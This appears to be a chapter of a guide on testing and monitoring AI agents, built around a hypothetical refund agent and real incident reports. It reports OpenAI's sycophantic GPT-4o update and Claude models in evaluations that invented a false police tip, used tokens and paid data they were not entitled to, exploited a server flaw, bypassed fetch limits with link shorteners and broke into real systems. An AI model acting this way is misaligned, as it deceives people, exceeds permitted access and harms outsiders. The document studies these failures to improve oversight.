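**Why nobody found the faults sooner.** Anthropic already used benchmarks, spot checks by engineers and canary releases. Its evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If a similar fault sent 0.8% of the refund agent's sessions to the wrong servers, and half of those failed as a result, the agent's success rate would fall from 93% to about 92.6%. Detecting that fall would take about 36,000 runs, by the formula in "Deciding how many runs a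 test needs".

Users began to complain in early August, but staff found it hard to tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August, when the complaints had become frequent and persistent enough to prompt one. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not suggest a single cause. Staff did not at first connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with a routine traffic change made that day. Privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the failures harder to reproduce.

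On 9 September, Anthropic named two faults in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Three days later, it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second fault. The postmortem, published by 17 September, lists three faults. A team that finds one convincing cause should therefore check whether it explains all the reports before closing the investigation.

Engineers rolled back the wrong TPU setting on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September, though the correction took until 16 September to reach all of Anthropic's own platforms. They rolled back the token-selection change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. They never reproduced that fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there too, which was sensible because they could not rule the fault out and a rollback would do little harm.

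Anthropic then replaced the approximate method with an exact one and added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. It developed evaluations that better distinguish a working server from a broken one, and committed to running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. The last change matters most for the routing fault, because a test that bypasses the customers' routers can't detect a mistake in them.

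### Claude Code in spring 2026

The following spring, users again complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Purpose | What went wrong | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
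| Deletion of old reasoning when a user resumed a session after an hour | Cheaper sessions | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn | 26 March to 10 April |
| A prompt limit of 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 in the final answer | Less wordy answers | The agent wrote worse code | 16 to 20 April |

The model service was unaffected. A refund shop that sent requests directly to the model would have seen no change, but one that had built its agent on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a software kit for making agents, could have had the same problems. Some of the control logic on the shop's dependency map may therefore belong to its provider.

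The first change was a deliberate trade-off: Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company explained the new setting to users inside the program, but many of them would rather have waited. More test runs would not have helped, because the company had measured the effect but misjudged what its customers wanted.

The second change contained a programming error. After someone returned to an idle session, the error repeatedly deleted the agent's record of why it had taken earlier steps. The agent became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The deletions also stopped the servers from reusing saved calculations, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances faster than expected.

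This error got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and ordinary tests run without a break. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers used. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

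The refund shop could test for such a fault by moving the clock forward an hour mid-session and then sending several more messages. One message would not reveal the fault, because the designers intended a single deletion.

The word limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations than before and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limits. The company says the damage came from the limits in combination with other prompt changes, so testing the same limits in an older prompt might have shown less damage.

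As in 2025, each fault affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began to investigate in early March but could not reproduce the problems at first, either in its evaluations or in its staff's use. By 14 April the complaints were national news, covered in Fortune by *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had by then fixed two of the faults. It introduced the third two days later and published its explanation on 23 April.

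The 2025 remedies were of limited use here because they concerned the servers, while the new faults lay in the prompt and the control software. Checks on the servers did help to narrow the search, because Anthropic could rule them out immediately. The company now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on every model for each change to Claude Code's system prompt, to test the prompt line by line, and to have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers receive. It also promises a longer trial period and a gradual release for changes that might make the agent less capable.

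Anthropic also tested whether its automated code reviewer could have caught the deletion bug. With access to all the relevant code, the reviewer found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. The test covered only one bug, and the engineers already knew where it was, so it is only weak evidence that the newer reviewer would catch future bugs.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

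OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

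The update did well on automated evaluations, including evaluations of the model's behaviour. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

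Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. People often like flattery, so their ratings reinforced the fault in training and then made the flattering model look better in testing. The refund shop would make the same mistake if it judged a new agent by customer satisfaction, because an agent that never deducted the restocking fee would score very well.

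OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and watched early use over the next two days. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was much quicker than the rollback, but it did not remove what the model had learned in training.

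OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when it can't measure them well and the A/B results look good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small changes, since it had not announced this update in advance.

### When testing reaches real systems

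In the cases so far, tests failed to prevent harm. A test can also cause harm if the agent being tested has access to real websites or accounts.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page gave no description. It left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form. The test instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms, according to *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), a report by the news site Bot Mutiny.

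Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until the company told them. They then found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it for investigation. The police say Anthropic called on 7 October, while the company says it called on 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

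Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts this and other incidents into four categories. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Bot Mutiny reports that in one case Claude Mythos 5, while helping a researcher with a statistics project, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic notified all of these agencies. The company considers the real-world impact minimal.

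Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built software that blocked all the described cases when staff tested it. Those cases make a good regression test, but passing it doesn't show that the software would block a kind of action nobody has seen yet.

Outside testers have had similar accidents. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network as an exercise. The institute deliberately gave the model internet access, which was its standard practice at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access in such tests.

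**Searching old test records.** In four other incidents, a wrong setting gave Claude models internet access during security tests, and they broke into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for such cases. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. The search, which relied on AI agents, missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found that batch in August while gathering records for an outside evaluator, and it contained the fourth incident, from January.

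The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The search turned up the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. The refund shop should also search its past sessions broadly. If it looked only at sessions that the agent had labelled "wrong item", it would miss customers whose complaint the agent had misread.

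**Keeping tests contained.** Tests of the refund agent could also affect people outside the shop. A test agent with a working email tool might tell a real customer that a refund was coming, or file a claim with a courier for a parcel that never existed. The shop should block all outgoing connections from the test system by default and allow only those that a test needs. It can replace the bank, the courier and the email service with harmless copies. The prompt should forbid outside contact as well, but a list of forbidden actions can easily omit one, as the Philadelphia case shows. Staff should also review test traces as promptly as live ones. These precautions make the tests less realistic and may make them easier for the agent to recognise, but a small live release with tight limits can cover some of what the tests miss.

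### Who noticed, and which check would have helped

The companies say which checks failed, but nobody has rerun these episodes with better ones, so the last column of this table is a judgement:

| Fault | Who noticed | Time until the company acted | A check that might have caught it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers, 2025 | Users | 30 days to the fix | Test requests sent through the customers' routers, with separate results for each group of servers |
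| Stray characters, 2025 | Not stated | 8 days to the rollback | An automatic search for unexpected characters in answers |
| Dropped tokens, 2025 | Anthropic for Haiku 3.5, users for Opus 3 | 9 days to the first rollback, 17 to the second | A comparison of the approximate and exact methods at many batch sizes |
| Lower reasoning effort, 2026 | Users | 34 days to the reversal | A trial that asked users which setting they preferred |
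| Repeated deletion, 2026 | Users | 15 days to the fix | A test that resumes an idle session and continues for several turns |
| Word limits, 2026 | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | 4 days to the reversal | The broader evaluations, run before release |
| Sycophancy, 2025 | Some testers before release, then OpenAI from early use and feedback | 4 days from the start of release to the start of the rollback | A sycophancy test with the power to block the release |
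| False police tip, 2026 | Anthropic | 72 days to discovery | A block on submitting forms, or daily review of test traces |

Most of the suggested checks are narrow. Repeating the existing evaluations more often would have caught few of these faults, because they used the wrong route, never left a session idle or did not measure the behaviour that changed. Several of the better checks also needed little computation. Searching every answer for stray Thai characters takes almost none, and one such answer is stronger evidence of a fault than a small dip in an average score.

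OpenAI reacted fastest, probably because its update reached everyone within two days and the change was obvious in ordinary conversation. Anthropic's routing fault at first affected fewer than 1% of requests. A gradual release limits how many people a fault can harm, but makes the fault harder to see unless somebody compares the affected group with the rest.

These cases can't show how often testing works. Companies seldom publish the faults their tests catch before release, and they can't publish the ones nobody has noticed. They also wrote most of these accounts themselves, often after public complaints.

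The refund shop should expect less help from its users than Anthropic got. Programmers can see that code is broken, and many can write a precise report, but most wrong refunds bring no complaint.

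## Writing an assurance claim and keeping it valid

An auditor or the refund shop's directors will want to know what they can conclude from the reviewed sessions, test results and alarms. An assurance claim states the conclusion in a form that other people can check. It has five parts: the behaviour it covers, the operating envelope, a numerical bound with a confidence level, the evidence, and the events that make the claim invalid.

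### A claim for the refund agent

Suppose software picked 200 sessions at random on each day of September. Staff graded all 6,000 and found 126 wrong refunds, or 2.1%. To find out how many errors staff miss, the shop also mixed in 30 old sessions with known wrong refunds, and staff caught all 30. The claim might be:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The agent pays the wrong amount, including duplicate payments |
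| Operating envelope | UK customers who write in English about one order under £200; up to 30,000 sessions a day; no organised fraud; the versions of the model, prompt, control logic, tools and refund policy recorded on 1 September |
| Bound and confidence | At most 3% of sessions, with 95% confidence |
| Evidence | 6,000 random sessions from September and 30 planted errors, graded under version 4 of the staff guide |
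| Events that end it | A change to any recorded version; an unexplained fingerprint alarm that lasts a day; an alarm for wrong refunds; a new kind of customer or request; the end of October |

The shop makes two estimates and allows a 2.5% risk of being wrong in each, which gives 95% confidence overall. From the 6,000 sessions, it estimates that staff would find an error in at most 2.5% of all sessions. From the 30 planted errors, it estimates that staff catch at least 88% of errors, because staff who catch fewer than 88% would have had under a 2.5% chance of catching all 30. Dividing 2.5% by 0.88 gives 2.8%, which the shop rounds up to 3%.

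The evidence comes from September, so applying it to October is a forecast that holds only if nothing important has changed. Pan and colleagues accept evidence only while the conditions behind it remain "materially unchanged", which is why the claim needs its last row. They also advise tying any published failure rate to a particular version of the measurement method. If the shop rewrites its grading guide, the September and October rates may differ even if the agent's behaviour has not changed.

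When one of the listed events happens, the shop withdraws the claim until it has retested the agent. The agent may be no worse than before, but the shop no longer has evidence of that. The end date covers changes that nobody notices.

### A tempting version

The shop's marketing staff might prefer to say, "Testing proves that our refund agent is 98% accurate for every customer and never pays the wrong person. It gets better every month, and round-the-clock monitoring guarantees that it will stay reliable."

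| Overreach | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "Testing proves" | A sample supports a bound at a stated confidence, and up to one such bound in 20 will be wrong |
| "98% accurate" | About 98% of sessions had no wrong payment, but another 5% failed in other ways, so the agent handled 93% correctly |
| "for every customer" | The 2% error rate is an average, and customers who received the wrong item may face a much higher one |
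| "never pays the wrong person" | Even if staff found no such payment in 6,000 sessions, the rule of three allows a rate of one in 2,000, or ten a day |
| "gets better every month" | One month's sample can't show a trend |
| "monitoring guarantees" | Monitoring can shorten a fault but can't prevent one |

The marketing version also leaves out the envelope and the end date, so a reader could apply it to German customers or to next year's model.

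Claims of improvement need particular care, even with many months of data. Pan and colleagues analysed reports from companies that tested self-driving cars on California's roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies had to report each time a car left autonomous mode, called a "disengagement". Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month, and the usual formula put this almost two standard errors from zero. But that formula assumes that disengagements are independent, and Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would produce. After the researchers corrected for the extra variation, Waymo's decline was indistinguishable from no change. The declines at Cruise and Pony AI could still be distinguished from no change after the correction.

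Wrong refunds may cluster too, for example on days when the order database has a fault. The shop should check for clustering before it announces a trend. It should also compare rates instead of counts. In the California data, the companies would have ranked differently by number of events than by events per mile.

### Four kinds of guarantee

People use "guarantee" for promises that rest on very different things:

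| Guarantee | Example | What it rests on | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeatability | A saved session produces the same tokens on every replay | A deterministic server, a fixed seed, recorded tool replies | A new model, new serving software or a different number of GPUs |
| Statistical bound | At most 3% of sessions end in a wrong refund, with 95% confidence | A random sample, reliable grading, stable conditions | A new version, different customers, graders who miss more errors |
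| Hard limit on consequences | The agent pays out at most £50,000 an hour | Payment software that the agent can't change | A wrong setting, or a second route to the bank |
| Promise to detect and respond | If wrong refunds double to 4%, staff take over within 12 days, 95% of the time | Daily reviews, an alarm, staff with authority to act | A smaller fault, skipped reviews, nobody on duty |

Exact repeatability helps engineers and auditors to reconstruct what happened, but an agent can repeat a wrong refund as faithfully as a right one.

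A statistical bound is the only one of the four that describes how often the agent fails. It is also the easiest to invalidate, since any update to the model can do so. A hard limit stays valid after an update because it doesn't depend on the model. If the payment tool can pay only the account that placed the order, that restriction is much stronger evidence that the agent won't pay the wrong person than 6,000 sessions without a failure. The shop should then word its claim as one about the tool.

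A promise to detect a fault within a set time has to allow for detection taking longer than average. The cumulative-sum alarm from the section on monitoring takes about six days on average to detect a doubling of wrong refunds, but in about one case in 20 it will take more than 11 days. Allowing 11 days for detection and one for staff to act gives 12 days, in which the agent could issue about 4,800 extra wrong refunds. The promise must also state the size of fault it covers, because a rise from 2% to 3% takes far longer to detect than a doubling.

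### Safety cases

A claim about refunds can fit in a table, but for a system that could injure people, engineers in fields such as aviation write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *AssuranceOps*, by DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, compares this to presenting a case in court. Its example is the claim that an autonomous ship can navigate safely in fog. The argument divides this into narrower claims that engineers can test, such as that the vision model copes with poor visibility and that the navigation system remains robust in those conditions.

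The refund claim also depends on narrower claims:

1. The 6,000 sessions fairly represent September's traffic. The evidence is that software chose them at random from the full list.
2. Staff recognise wrong refunds. The evidence is the 30 planted errors.
3. The agent and its customers are much the same in October. The evidence is the unchanged version records and the absence of alarms.

If any of these is false, the 3% bound no longer follows. The third is the weakest, since the provider may have changed something that the shop's probes can't detect. Writing the argument out shows the shop where more evidence would help most.

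### Updating a safety case automatically

Engineers have traditionally written safety cases by hand as long documents. DNV warns that teams often update them only sporadically once a system is in use, so the document no longer describes the system. This is a serious problem for an agent whose prompt might change every week. Several recent proposals therefore connect the safety case to the software that builds, tests and monitors the system.

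DNV proposes that teams revisit the relevant parts of the assurance case whenever the system changes, a problem appears or new evidence arrives. They would work out which claims a change affects and reuse the evidence for the rest. DNV sells assurance services and gives no results from using the method, so its account doesn't show how well the method works.

Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI 2026) gives a more detailed design. Each piece of evidence becomes a machine-readable record containing the property measured, a description, the metric, the value, the conditions, and a hash that ties the record to an exact version of a file or model. Rules combine these records into claims about the whole system. When a component changes, software rechecks only what depends on it and reuses the other stored results.

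Zhao illustrates this with an invented chatbot that answers questions from a collection of 8,000 documents, which are 95% accurate. When the team adds 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate, the software calculates a new accuracy of 92%, the average weighted by number of documents. Later, automated checks on a sample of 1,000 live questions find that factual errors have risen from 2% to 5%. The safety policy requires a rate below 3%, so the software alerts an engineer. It also restores the previous version of the chatbot because the rate is above 4%.

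The example shows how quickly such a system could act, but also how its rules can mislead. The 92% figure describes the documents, but users care about the answers. If half of all questions concern the new documents, the average accuracy of the material behind the answers is only 87.5%. Zhao suggests that errors rose because users had begun asking about topics that the documents cover poorly. An older version would probably cover those topics no better, so the rollback might not help either.

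Another of Zhao's rules gives a pair of models that vote together the lower of their two robustness scores, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give 0.6. Zhao calls this conservative. But if the pair succeeds only when both models are right, and they fail on different inputs, it could succeed as little as 40% of the time.

Levy and Berger aim for something more modest, which may be easier to achieve. Their July 2026 framework is for staff who build agents without engineering training. Each agent gets a "readiness contract", a short list of conditions that software checks on a schedule and after changes. For the refund agent, the list might be:

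- The order database and refund policy are reachable.
- A test search for "wrong colour" finds the exception to the restocking fee.
- The payment tool returns the expected fields.
- The final message contains an amount and an order number.
- A named person owns the agent and receives its alerts.

An agent that fails one of these checks isn't ready for use, but passing them all doesn't guarantee that it will pay the right amount. Levy and Berger say they are not trying to prove correctness. Their prototype, a customised version of ChatGPT, reached the expected finding in all six test scenarios, but they wrote both the scenarios and the expected findings themselves. They did not measure how many real faults it would miss or how many false alarms it would raise. They also point out that the auditor is itself a language model and can drift like the agents it checks.

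The prototype can return "unknown" when it lacks evidence. If the shop asks whether its provider's servers have changed and the provider publishes nothing, "unknown" is the right result. A system that could record only a pass or a fail would hide the lack of evidence.

The main objection to an automated safety case is that it can refresh the evidence without anyone re-examining the argument. Suppose that in October, to save time, the refund shop's staff start reading session summaries written by the agent's own model instead of full traces. The measured error rate falls from 2.1% to 1.2%. An automated safety case would record fresh evidence, lower the bound and report an improvement. But if the model overlooked a policy clause when it paid a refund, it may overlook the same clause when it writes the summary. The planted errors tested staff who read full traces, so the second step of the argument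 no longer has any support.

Zhao accepts that automation works best for evidence that is certain and easy to measure. For other matters, the paper proposes a signed expert review that software cannot replace. This review is a partial answer, because a signature can become as outdated as a test result, and Zhao does not say when one should expire. When evidence conflicts, a team could use the worst result, weight sources by how much it trusts them, or pass the question to a person.

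Zhao's design also lets one piece of evidence depend on another. The shop could accept a month's error rate only if staff had passed a planted-error test that month, reading sessions the same way they did when measuring the rate. This rule would catch the problem with the summaries, but only if someone thought to add it beforehand.

A sensible compromise is to let software withdraw a claim but let only a person renew it. If the software withdraws a claim by mistake, the shop has to retest, but a mistaken renewal leaves people relying on a false claim. Before renewing, the person should check whether each step of the argument still holds, even if every test has passed.

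### What the law requires

A law can require a company to monitor its system, to achieve a certain level of performance, or both. The European Union's AI Act requires both, mostly for systems it classes as high-risk. These are AI systems that are regulated products or safety components of such products, and systems for use in eight listed areas, including education and the administration of justice.

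Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that puts it on the market, to monitor that system. The provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements (activeMind.legal, *Article 72*). According to the Act's preamble, the purpose is to let providers learn from experience and correct problems in good time (European Commission, *Recital 155*).

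The date from which this binds anyone is complicated, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026:

| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, formally including Article 72 |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the eight listed areas |
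| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products |

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. It did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 72, according to the amended dates reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Until the postponed sections apply, there are no high-risk systems in the legal sense, so Article 72 probably has no practical effect before December 2027. Even then, most high-risk systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. An exempt agent could therefore lose its exemption if a new model version counts as a significant change.

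The amendment also made the Commission's forthcoming template for monitoring plans voluntary instead of compulsory. The provider must still write a plan and include it in the system's technical documentation.

Article 72 does not set a maximum error rate. Other parts of the Act require accuracy and robustness, but they don't give a number either. Technical standards could make these requirements more precise, and a system that conforms to the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they had by then published only one standard, on how providers should manage quality.

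Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that accuracy, consistency and robustness are poor measures of an agent's performance. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. It found popular drinks to sell, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. An improved version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Scoring accuracy requires a right answer for each decision, and it is hard to say what the right prices were. Accuracy is easier to score for refunds, because the shop's policy usually determines the amount.

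The refund agent would come under the Act if the shop offered it to customers in Germany. It would almost certainly not be high-risk, since refunds are neither a regulated product nor one of the listed areas, so Article 72 would not apply, but ordinary law still would. Pan and colleagues mention *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible in 2024 after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A customer who is owed £40 and receives £36 has the same kind of complaint, and the shop could not defend itself by showing that its error rate is below 3%.

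The code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary code for companies such as the refund agent's model provider, and it explains in detail how they can meet their duties under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it requires extensive measures on cybersecurity and against misuse. The Commission treats the code as a practical way to comply, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas following an official standard would. For the shop, a provider's signature on the code is some evidence of careful management, but it does not show how often the model will misread a refund policy.

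**Machinery.** The July amendment removes AI in machinery from most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add equivalent rules to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those rules must reflect the Act's requirements for the systems themselves, as well as its duties to monitor them and report serious incidents. If an industrial robot's emergency stop relies on AI, the robot's maker will therefore have to meet health and safety requirements as well as monitor the robot in use, so careful monitoring would not excuse an emergency stop that fails too often.

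### Who should check the claim

The refund shop knows its agent best, but it also has the most to gain from a favourable result. An outside assessor can be more independent, though how useful the check is depends on what the assessor is allowed to do.

The British government's framework for its own AI projects, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, has outside assessors review evidence that the project has produced. It also suggests that high-risk systems may need an external audit before launch. Reviewing evidence can reveal a wrong formula or a missing test, but it is less likely to reveal that staff quietly left difficult sessions out of the sample.

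To check the refund claim properly, an assessor would need to draw the random sample from the full list of sessions, choose the planted errors, and regrade some sessions without seeing the staff's verdicts. The assessor would also need the order records, the version history and a list of all alarms, including those the shop dismissed. Most of this would take little work, because the shop already holds the records. Regrading 300 sessions would take about 15 hours.

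The shop and the assessor also have to agree on what the assessor may publish. Restrictions on publication matter more for AI systems than for most products. If a company delays a report by two months and updates its model in the meantime, the report describes a system that customers no longer use. An agreed scope can also leave out the question that matters most to a customer. Readers should therefore check which version the assessor examined, what the assessor was not allowed to examine, and whether the company removed anything from the report.

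An outside assessment of the provider's model would not cover the shop's prompt, tools or refund policy, so the shop needs its own assessor for its claim. The shop should agree the fee in advance, so that payment does not depend on the result, and let the assessor publish a failure as freely as a pass. It should also ask its model provider for advance notice of changes, because the assessor can't tell the shop that a claim has expired without knowing that the model has changed.
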